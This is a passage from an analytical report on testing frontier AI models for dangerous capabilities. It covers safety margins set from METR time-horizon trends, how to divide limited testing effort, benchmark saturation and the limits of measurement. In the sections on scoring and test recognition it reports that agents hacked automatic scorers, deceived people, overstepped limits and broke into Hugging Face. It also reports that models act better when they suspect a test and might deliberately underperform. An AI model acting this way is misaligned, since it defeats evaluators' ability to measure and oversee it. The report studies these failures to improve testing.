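Over a delay *T*, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*), where *D* is the doubling time. In ten months, it grows about 2.7-fold if the doubling time is seven months and about 7.5-fold if it is 105 days. The tests' alarm threshold would need to be below the dangerous level by at least that factor for the safeguards to be ready in time.

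The 105-day figure lies between METR's two recent estimates. Doubling the speed of progress would also shorten the seven-month trend to 105 days. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing roughly twice as fast as before.

If a company sets its safety margin by the slower trend but the faster one holds, its 2.7-fold margin will last only five months. A model that had just passed could then become dangerous before the next scheduled test.

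Anthropic's 2025 policy treated the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours as an early warning of automated AI research. If a model had a one-hour horizon on the day of a test, its successor ten months later would have a horizon of 2.7 hours on the slower trend, near the bottom of the warning range. On the faster trend, the horizon would be 7.5 hours, and the company could miss almost the whole range while it waited for results and safeguards.

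The longest delay under this schedule is ten months. If a model is equally likely to cross the line at any point between tests, the average wait for the next test is three months and the average total delay is seven months. A margin that covers only the average delay will often be too small.

### Which delay to cut

Saving a month at any stage of the process reduces the growth by the same proportion, so the choice of where to save time depends on the resources needed to save a month at each stage.

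| Change | Longest delay | Growth, seven-month doubling | Growth, 105-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 2.7-fold | 7.5-fold |
| Test every three months | 7 months | 2.0-fold | 4.1-fold |
| Analyze results in two weeks | 9.5 months | 2.6-fold | 6.7-fold |
| Have safeguards ready in advance | 7 months | 2.0-fold | 4.1-fold |

Analysis is the stage where a company can save the least time, and skipping checks to save a week might produce the wrong answer. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, even though the runs should in theory take about a day, because staff have to fix broken tasks, restart runs and check whether the model cheated.

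The interval between tests is usually the easiest delay to shorten, as long as the extra tests are quick. Anthropic's experience in 2024 suggests that running the full set of tests every three months takes too much staff time. But a company can run automated tests on each new version of a model and start the full set only when the scores jump. Anthropic's 2025 policy worked roughly this way, with a preliminary assessment to decide whether a model needed comprehensive testing.

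Quick tests stop helping once models pass nearly all of them, as has happened in biology. Preparing safeguards in advance then becomes the better option, although it takes more work. Engineers have to build protections that the company may not need for months, and these will block some legitimate users if switched on early. Later models need less work because a filter that works for one model can be adapted for the next.

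### Whether a "sixfold" margin means anything

The calculation so far has capability growing 2.7-fold or 7.5-fold, but the multiple depends on the scale used to measure it. In Anthropic's example of ninefold yearly progress, effective compute rises 6.2-fold in ten months. On METR's older trend, time horizon rises 2.7-fold in the same period. A sixfold margin in effective compute might therefore give a company no more time than a 2.7-fold margin in time horizon.

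Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available scale of AI capability has equal units. Someone who gets six out of ten on a math test is probably better at math than someone who gets four, but not 50% better. Likewise, a model with a higher score is probably more capable, but the score does not show by how much. Time horizons have the same problem. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

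If Lewis is right, a model that scores one-sixth of the alarm level might need years of work to become dangerous, or it might need only one small improvement. Lewis also doubts that progress sped up in 2024. METR's task set combines very short tasks with longer ones, and if the longer ones separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress would look like an acceleration once models reached them. In that case, the 105-day calculation may be too pessimistic.

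Two statistical checks give the time horizon some support. One of them, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check also could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would be an important bias.

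*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined how task length relates to difficulty for 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. The same multiple may therefore represent a more consistent increase in difficulty for current models than it did for those of a few years ago, at least on software tasks. This does not answer Lewis's main objection, because difficulty on METR's tasks is not the same as general capability, let alone danger.

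Even if the objection is entirely correct, part of the calculation still works. A company can add up the ten months of delay without a scale of capability, and it can ask whether a model that passes today, or its successor, is likely to reach the threshold within that time.

To judge whether it tests often enough, a developer can track concrete milestones, as *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* recommends in place of a single overall number. In biology, these might be answering an expert's questions, finding the mistake in a failed experiment, and guiding a novice through a harmless procedure as hard as making a weapon. If models took eight months to get from one milestone to the next, and the threshold comes just after the latest one, ten months between tests is too long, whatever the multiple. This method needs only a rough ordering of abilities, and Lewis accepts that tests can provide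 one. But it still assumes that the next steps will take about as long as the previous ones.

### A forecast that was too low

A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, shows how quickly progress can outrun an estimate based on the past trend. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes extending the long-run trend to just under 20 hours by the end of the year, then raising the estimate to 24 in case progress had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but by March Cotra already thought the forecast much too conservative.

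Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Taken at face value, the increase from 293 to 719 minutes was about 2.5-fold, so one release would have used up nearly all of a 2.7-fold margin meant to last ten months. Some releases bring more progress than others, and a smooth trend line doesn't show how large a single jump can be.

A safety margin based on Cotra's forecast would probably have been too thin, but one forecast does not show that every developer makes the same mistake. A model's time horizon on software tasks can also rise much faster than its ability to help with a weapon.

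The middle estimate of even an unbiased forecast would be a poor basis for a safety margin, because progress would exceed it about half the time. The upper end of the forecast is a better guide. Cotra's median of 24 hours implied a nearly fivefold increase over the year, but the 80th percentile was 40 hours, an eightfold increase. A company that planned for the higher figure would add safeguards to some models earlier than necessary, but it would be much less likely to add them too late.

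## Dividing limited testing effort

More frequent tests and wider safety margins both require staff and time. A company that tracks four dangers and releases a new model every few months cannot study every danger in depth for every model. It must choose which tests to run, on which models, and how thoroughly.

### What the tests cost

Testing depends on five scarce resources: specialist staff, data on how well people do the tasks given to models, computing time, time before release, and experts with security clearances.

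Evaluators need to understand both AI and the danger they are testing for. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, a suitable evaluator might have a relevant PhD, have developed a widely used evaluation method, or have worked in the field for three years. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies, reports that Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe Claude Opus 4.7 for help with known weapons.

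A score is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do on the same test. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on questions about 52 laboratory protocols and compared it with 12 experts with PhDs. The 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4%, so a model that scored 40% would beat most of them.

Human comparisons get more expensive as tasks get longer. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, and its hardest tasks take them about 30 hours. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), testing stronger models requires tasks of perhaps 160 hours, and each person's attempt at one would cost at least $8,000. Recruiting programmers may be harder than paying them, because many would have to quit their jobs to take part.

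Uplift trials, which compare how well people do with and without a model's help, take far more hours. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-participant laboratory trial mentioned in the first section, which ran for eight weeks with 39 four-hour sessions. The 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions together put in about 18,000 hours. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026.

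Even a trial of this size left a lot of uncertainty. Only four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core procedure, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A threefold effect is therefore unlikely, but the trial did not establish that the models helped at all.

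Studies done on a computer need no laboratory but can still be slow. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy answered biology questions over two months. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills did longer coding tasks.

Computing time matters most when a model needs many attempts or long ones. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 through each of 15 simulated network attacks 16 times. With fewer runs, OpenAI would have saved money but might have missed an ability that shows up only occasionally.

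Testing AI models for nuclear weapons risks requires experts with security clearances. The EU Code lets companies use proxy tasks in place of classified ones, but someone who knows the classified material still has to judge whether a proxy is any good.

The European Commission considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, including the time to design, debug and analyze them. For both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before release was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute. The two figures are not quite comparable, because outsiders can prepare their tests before they get access.

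| Work | People or money | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at a 160-hour programming task | At least $8,000 | 160 hours |
| Computer-based biology study | 57 novices | Two months for the nontechnical group |
| Laboratory uplift trial | 153 novices | Eight weeks, then about six months to publication |
| Typical evaluation under the EU Code | A qualified team | At least 20 business days |
| Longest outside access before release, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Varies by evaluator | Two to three weeks |

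### Quick tests first

One way to save effort is to give every model tests that take little work and study only some models in depth. OpenAI calls its two levels "scalable evaluations" and "deep dives". The scalable evaluations are automated, and OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a capability threshold. If a model scores lower, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can conclude that it has not reached the threshold and recommend no further action. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a deep dive, which might include a laboratory study, attacks by human experts or tests by an outside organization.

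Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar arrangement. If a model met neither the compute trigger nor the calendar trigger described in the previous section, the company did no further testing unless its Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it. For a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and serious threats, and show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful help from the model.

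Screening models before studying them in depth can save a lot of expert time. In a hypothetical example, a deep study takes 40 expert-days and a quick screen takes two. Studying ten versions of a model in depth would take 400 expert-days. If only one raises concern in screening, screening all ten and studying that one would take 60.

But a quick screen can miss a dangerous model. A company that studies only the models the screen flags will never learn how often this happens, so it also has to study some that passed. OpenAI says that periodic deep dives should validate its automated tests, but its framework does not specify how often. Choosing a few passing models at random would give a better estimate of the miss rate than waiting for someone to become suspicious.

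### Judging several models together

Developers often release several versions of what is largely the same model. Some are distilled, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Others are quantized, which means storing the model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. If the original was below the High threshold, OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for these versions unless it has reason to believe capability has increased significantly. Anthropic also expects to analyze similar models together in its Risk Reports and to justify each grouping.

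Grouping models makes sense when they differ mainly in size or cost. It is riskier when one of them has had extra training in a dangerous field. A small model can be worse than a larger model in the group at most things and still be better at virology if its developer trained it on virology. OpenAI's rule makes an exception for unexpected increases in capability, but someone has to test the model in the right field to notice one.

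The EU Code has more detailed rules for reusing an earlier assessment. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk by comparing it with a safe reference model. The comparison has to meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences or small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
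- The company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

If the new model qualifies, the company does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators for that risk. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk from the research organization FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that releases Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar protections, it has very little left to do for them.

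The rule works well in that example because the most capable model gets the full assessment, but it has weaknesses in other cases. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's full process, provided the company understands it well and has no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Quick tests may also give two models the same near-perfect score when one is much more capable. And if each approved model became the reference for the next, small increases could add up over several releases.

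A reference model can also turn out to be less safe than the company thought. The European Commission then gives the company six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. That is a long time, since a developer may release two or three new models in six months.

A company can also save effort by reporting at set intervals, as Anthropic does with its Risk Reports, instead of writing a full analysis for every release. Staff can then examine the company's models and safeguards as a whole without repeating the same material for each release. But some reviews then come after the decision. When Anthropic starts using a riskier model internally between reports, the next report has to discuss whether that decision still looks reasonable. The separate updates described in the previous section only partly solve this problem.

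### Which studies are worth doing

A company still has to decide which danger to study first, because these methods don't rank dangers. One way is to estimate the value of each study, which is the chance that it will change the company's decision multiplied by the harm the company would then avoid.

Suppose a company has 100 expert-days before a release and is considering three studies. The numbers below are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units.

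| Study | Expert-days | Chance of changing the decision | Harm then avoided | Value | Value per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | 40 | 0.25 | 60 | 15 | 0.38 |
| Biology | 60 | 0.10 | 100 | 10 | 0.17 |
| Cyber | 30 | 0.30 | 20 | 6 | 0.20 |

All three studies would take 130 days and the company has only 100, so it has to drop one. AI research and biology together have a value of 25, AI research and cyber 21, and biology and cyber 16. The best choice is therefore AI research and biology, which uses all 100 days. The cyber study has a higher value per day than the biology study, so a company that picked studies by value per day would choose AI research and cyber. It would then have 30 days left over, which is too few for biology.

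This result assumes that each study is done in full or not at all. If the biologists could do a shorter study in those 30 days, the company could test all three subjects. That would be the better plan if the shorter study had a value of more than 4, meaning more than about a 4% chance of changing the decision.

Small changes in the estimates can also change the choice. If the biology study has a 0.05 chance of changing the decision instead of 0.10, its value falls to 5. AI research and biology are then worth 20 together, and the company should choose AI research and cyber, which are worth more. The two plans are equally good when the chance is 0.06. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within a few percentage points. The calculation therefore can't reliably separate two close options, but it does show the company which estimate to debate.

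The formula is more useful for finding studies that are not worth doing. If every likely score would lead to the same decision, the test has no value for that decision, however dangerous the subject. For example, in 2026 Anthropic was already acting as though its models could help people make known biological weapons. Another quick test of that ability would be worth little unless a low score could lead the company to relax its safeguards. A test of whether the model could help design a new weapon might be worth much more, because the result could show that stronger protections are needed.

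A study that finishes after release can't change the decision to release, though it can still lead the company to withdraw the model or inform decisions about the next one. A fair comparison would count that value and subtract the harm from false alarms, such as blocking legitimate biologists. It would also recognize that expert-days are not interchangeable, since a virologist can't do much for a test of a model's ability to do AI research.

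### What companies disclose about their choices

Companies publish much more about which tests they run than about how they divide their effort. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of their risk assessments covers the topics tested, the methods and the size of some expert groups, but does not break down staff time or spending by danger. For GPT-5.5, it lists nine biological and chemical evaluations, five in cybersecurity and four in AI self-improvement. These counts are a poor guide to effort because an automated set of 350 questions counts as one item, as does all the biological testing by two outside organizations.

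OpenAI discloses one priority, which is to put biological tests ahead of chemical ones because biological attacks could be more severe. It then uses the biological results to judge the whole chemical and biological category. This saves time but could miss a model that is unusually good at chemistry. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that meeting its security standard would require about 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks, a figure that does not cover capability testing.

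The companies' documents also show that they do not run uplift trials for every model. Anthropic ran one for Opus 4.6, in which experts with PhDs worked out how to reconstruct a difficult virus, but none for Opus 4.7. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of a randomized uplift trial by OpenAI since its GPT-5 documentation. Skipping the trial can be reasonable when a new model is only slightly better than one the company has already studied, but it becomes harder to defend as small improvements accumulate.

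Companies can also share the cost of testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and helped fund a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories that included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a trial can measure how much several companies' models help novices, so each company doesn't need to find its own laboratory and participants.

### Short testing periods

Release dates limit how much testing a company can do, and competition puts pressure on those dates. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to evaluate o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources described less thorough testing and too few resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester called the change "reckless" and argued that more powerful models needed more caution (City AM's *OpenAI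 cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*). With GPT-4, testers discovered some dangers only two months into their work, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*.

Critics also objected to which models OpenAI tested. The company had promised to check whether people could misuse specially trained versions of its models, for example to make biological weapons, but had reportedly done this only for older, weaker models. It also ran some tests on checkpoints, which are versions saved before training is complete. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

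Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, defended the company's balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient, that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and that no common standard required the special training. In the framework it published a few days later, OpenAI added that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training, so it could release models more often and needed tests that could keep up.

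OpenAI is right that the number of days spent testing is a poor measure of quality. A test that once took a month of manual work may now be automated and take an afternoon, and a small update to a well-studied model does not need another six months of testing. But short testing is defensible only if somebody has recently done the slower work that shows whether the quick tests can be trusted. If OpenAI had done its most demanding biological tests only on older models, as the report said, it had weak grounds for relying on quick tests of o3.

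Some of this has since improved. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI released the same version of GPT-5.5 that it had put through its final round of safety tests. But outside testers finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. Meta's outside tests of Muse Spark, by contrast, finished before broad internal use.

Anthropic acknowledges a similar pressure in its plans for improving safeguards, saying that this work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It publishes goals partly to make sure the work gets enough staff and money. Published goals for testing could help in the same way, especially if they set a number of expert-days for each danger.

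Slow studies are the hardest to complete before a fixed release date. Hiring more biologists does not make cells grow faster, so an eight-week trial cannot be finished in three weeks. A company can start the trial early, using a checkpoint or the previous model, and OpenAI's framework permits assessing a model partway through development. The company must then show that the finished model is not much more capable than the one in the trial. A few quick tests can show this only if they are still hard enough to tell the two models apart.

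## Keeping tests informative as models improve

A test helps with a decision only if different results could lead to different decisions. Tests lose this quality as models improve, and evaluators can rarely tell from the score alone. A model that scores 95% may have seen the answers or found a way around the task, and one that scores 20% may have held back or had poor tools. Evaluators need other evidence to tell whether a score reflects the model's ability.

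### Saturation

MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to genetics, is a typical example of a test that became less informative as models improved. When researchers published it in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, and Lee reports that frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating. Differences within such a narrow range could be noise, and AI companies have stopped reporting the score.

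*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks to find out how common this is. It drew these mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers, and kept only those with clear scoring rules and enough public results. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each, such as its age, its size and who wrote the questions.

Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap. If the scores are *s*₁ and *s*₅ and the standard error of the difference is *SE*, the index is exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅)/*SE*)²). It is close to 1 when noise could easily explain the gap and close to 0 when the gap is clear. The researchers calculate the standard error as if a benchmark with *n* questions had only √*n*, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. For a benchmark with 400 questions and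 scores of 92% and 88%, the standard error is about 9.5 percentage points and the index is 0.84. If the scores were 90% and 60%, the index would be below 0.01.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old.

Several common precautions made no clear difference to saturation. Benchmarks with secret questions were about as saturated as public ones, and open-ended benchmarks held up no better than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks seemed more durable than English ones mostly because they were newer. Newer benchmarks and those with more questions were less saturated, and benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age.

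Some of these results are weaker than they look. Only four of the benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a benefit from keeping benchmarks private. The advantage of larger benchmarks is partly built into the index, because the formula gives them a smaller error. The count of 29 also depends on the square-root rule. Using the full number of questions instead would make the errors smaller, so fewer benchmarks would count as saturated. When the researchers tried this, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band, out of five.

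Risk assessors need a somewhat different measure, because they have to separate harmless ability from dangerous ability, while the index shows whether a benchmark can separate the best models from one another. If the five best models all score 10% on a hard test of laboratory planning, the index will be high, but the low scores are still reassuring. A test becomes less useful to an assessor once a model already known to be harmless passes it. After that, a pass by a newer model is no evidence of danger, and only a failure is reassuring.

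Regulators face the same problem when they write specific benchmarks into their rules. Akhtar and Reuel warn in their slides on the study that benchmarks often become outdated faster than governments can update the rules.

### Leaked answers and weak elicitation

Test questions posted online can end up in a model's training data. Evaluators can check for this by rewording the questions or writing new ones of the same difficulty. If the score drops sharply, the model had probably learned the old answers. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, including leaks, wrong answers and unclear questions, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied.

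They also cite OpenAI's findings about SWE-bench Verified, the hand-checked version of the software benchmark described in the first section. Scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant software projects in training, and some of the automatic checks rejected working solutions. Because the first problem raised scores and the second lowered them, adjusting the total in one direction could not correct it. Keeping questions secret still makes sense for tests of dangerous abilities because it prevents memorization, even if it does not prevent saturation.

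Weak elicitation makes models look less capable than they are. Evaluators can detect it when a score rises although the model has not changed, as happened when researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo better software for exploiting memory flaws. Before the main tests, METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose the tools for each model. Afterward, it checks whether the model had enough tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. Evaluators can also double the token limit and rerun the test. If the score still rises, they have not yet found the model's limit, though finding it may take a lot of computing time.

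### Models that exploit the scoring

An agent can sometimes satisfy an automatic scorer without doing the task, for example by changing the file that the scorer reads. When this happens, the score doesn't match what a person sees when reading the record of the run. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. It has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program scores it.

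Cheating is a particular problem on the hardest tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes apparently successful runs on long tasks in which the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were an extreme case. Evaluators have few tasks hard enough to show the limits of the strongest models, and automatic scores are least trustworthy on those tasks.

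### Models that recognize tests

Models can often tell when they are being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes models that are typically aware of being tested and that can, and do, choose to behave better. Evaluation awareness most undermines tests of what a model tends to do. For example, a model that would sabotage its developer's code might write honest code whenever it suspects that someone is checking. METR therefore put little weight on standard tests of this kind in its first industry-wide risk report.

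Evaluation awareness can also affect capability evaluations, because a model that recognizes a test of weapons knowledge could deliberately answer badly. One possible sign is uneven scores. If a model does well on difficult chemistry but fails easier questions whenever they involve weapons, the evaluators should find out whether it is refusing, deliberately answering badly or lacking the knowledge.

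The most direct sign that a model suspects it is being tested is a mention of this in its written reasoning. METR is also exploring probes, which search a model's internal activity for the same suspicion. Neither method can show that a model is unaware of a test, because the model may not write down what it has noticed and a probe may miss it.

Another approach is to build simulations so realistic that the model cannot distinguish them from ordinary use, but METR is unsure whether this is feasible. A newer model may recognize a simulation that its predecessor could not, so evaluators would have to keep improving it. METR may also study how companies could track and investigate bad behavior in real use. Studying these incidents avoids the problem of artificial tests, but companies can only do so after the model is in use.

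### Why estimates become so uncertain at the top

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Estimating it requires tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. If the model completes nearly everything, the results set a lower limit on the horizon but hardly any upper one, so the range of plausible values widens rather than the estimate leveling off as MMLU scores did.

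The curve from the section on testing schedules shows the difficulty. Suppose one model has a horizon of 40 hours, another has a horizon of 200 hours, and the curve's steepness is 1. The table gives each model's expected number of successes on ten tasks of each length.

| Length of task for a person | Successes, 40-hour horizon | Successes, 200-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 9.5 | 9.9 |
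| 8 hours | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| 30 hours | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| 80 hours | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| 160 hours | 2.0 | 5.6 |

The two models perform almost equally well on short tasks, although one has five times the horizon of the other. Their results differ clearly on the 80-hour tasks, but METR's old task set stopped at about 30 hours and had few tasks near that length. With only two 30-hour tasks, the expected difference between the models would be less than one success, and a single broken or gamed task could hide it.

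METR ran into this problem in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. Its estimate was about 12 hours, but the interval ran from a little under half that to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

In May METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and on the same day added its warning about measurements above 16 hours. In June the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on whether evaluators counted runs in which the model gamed the task as failures, counted them as successes or left them out. With so few informative tasks left, that choice can affect the estimate more than the model's actual ability does.

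Also in June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, and did not find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before. By September METR had little left to measure with, and it relied mainly on one task and on information from Anthropic when it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on work that is easy to check (METR, 2026). The task was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, where the aim is to train a small language model as fast as possible.

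### METR's November 2026 update

METR's latest measurements come from the update that Kinniment and colleagues published on November 20. They added tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. The length of task that frontier models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. That is close to the faster of the two rates used earlier to calculate safety margins.

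Some of the new tasks depend on judgment and have no answer that a program can check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's own research. METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

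Models are also improving at this kind of work. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But the set contains only a few judgment tasks, so it is hard to estimate how fast models are improving. METR's Matt Putz said such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

The update extends METR's range, but the human times are less certain because most are now estimates. The trend is therefore stronger evidence that models are still improving fast on checkable work than that any one model can do exactly a week of that work. It is weaker evidence about research that requires someone to decide what is worth doing.

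### Longer tasks

Adding longer tasks is the most direct remedy for saturation, and it has worked before. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the upper end of its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more.

Measuring the rest would be expensive. Suppose METR wanted 20 tasks of 160 hours each and paid three people to attempt each one. Together they would work 9,600 hours and cost at least $480,000 at METR's minimum rate, not counting task design. If the work took six months, time horizons would grow about 3.2-fold at the November pace, so a set with tasks three times as long as the horizon at the start could be nearly saturated by the time it was finished.

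Estimated times are cheaper but introduce other errors. In the reanalysis described earlier, ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%, and that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially as task sets grow longer, so readers can see how well human time still predicts difficulty for AI.

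Evaluators can avoid some of the work by using existing software. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research group Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Evaluators check the result against the original program, so nobody has to write a solution. However, agents can already complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks, and copying a program requires little judgment about what to build.

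Very long tasks also make it less clear what the test represents. METR (2026) notes that its tasks are self-contained, but most work that takes people months involves collaboration. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone on a three-year project if a manager gave it ordinary feedback, or it might be able to do the job alone. METR cannot say which, because none of its tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person.

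### Uplift trials

Uplift trials have no maximum score, but they are slow and expensive, as the previous section described, and a fair comparison is now hard to get. METR's first trial with experienced software developers found that early-2025 models slowed them down. In the follow-up, some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up the work. The trial therefore lost many of the cases in which AI would have helped most, and METR thinks the real effect was larger than the data showed. Many developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

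METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tried a design that avoids these problems. Participants had eight hours of active work to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to help. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

Participants have less reason to drop out when nobody has to work without AI, and they cannot choose which tasks to leave out. But the design compares only two models, so it can show whether risk has grown, but not how high it is. A company would need good evidence that the older model was safe to judge the newer one this way. The pilot also used only one task, with an easily measured result, and the speed-up could be quite different for planning a research program or working in a laboratory.

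### Combining many tests

An index can stay informative after some of its tests have saturated. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts the results of many benchmarks on a single scale, so a model that gets nearly everything right on the old benchmarks can still be compared with others on the harder ones. This takes much less work than building a new test, because most of the scores already exist.

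METR used the index to estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. Mowshowitz gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, which shows how imprecise even a broad index can be when measuring a change in speed over a few months.

An index also shares the weaknesses of its parts. If most of the benchmarks have answers that a program can check, a high overall score is weak evidence of good judgment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models actual work tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's own index. Averaging can also hide a large gain in one dangerous field, so a company still needs separate tests for each.

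### Evidence from real use

Companies can also look at how models do on the work that employees give them. In November OpenAI reported that its models did worse on these tasks than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the size of the gap using data from OpenAI and Google. Faisal reports that the length of task models complete 80% of the time is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The lengths predicted from the models' benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long.

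Part of the gap may come from tasks nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. Suppose 15% of employees' requests are impossible because they lack essential information. To reach 80% overall, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the rest, and it might manage that only on very short tasks. Its 80% horizon could then be a few minutes even if it usually succeeds at much longer work. Naam's comparison is still a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the amount of office work a model can take over.

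How much this matters for risk depends on the threat. A hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, so hacking is closer to METR's checkable tasks than to most office work. Poor results on messy assignments should therefore give a company little reassurance about cyberattacks. They are better evidence about whether a model could run a research program alone.

Real-use data takes little extra effort to collect because the work is happening anyway, but it mostly stays inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on such internal evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations even for people who could see it. Employees' requests do not include attempts to build weapons, so ordinary use provides almost no evidence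 about some of the worst dangers.

### Tests of research ability

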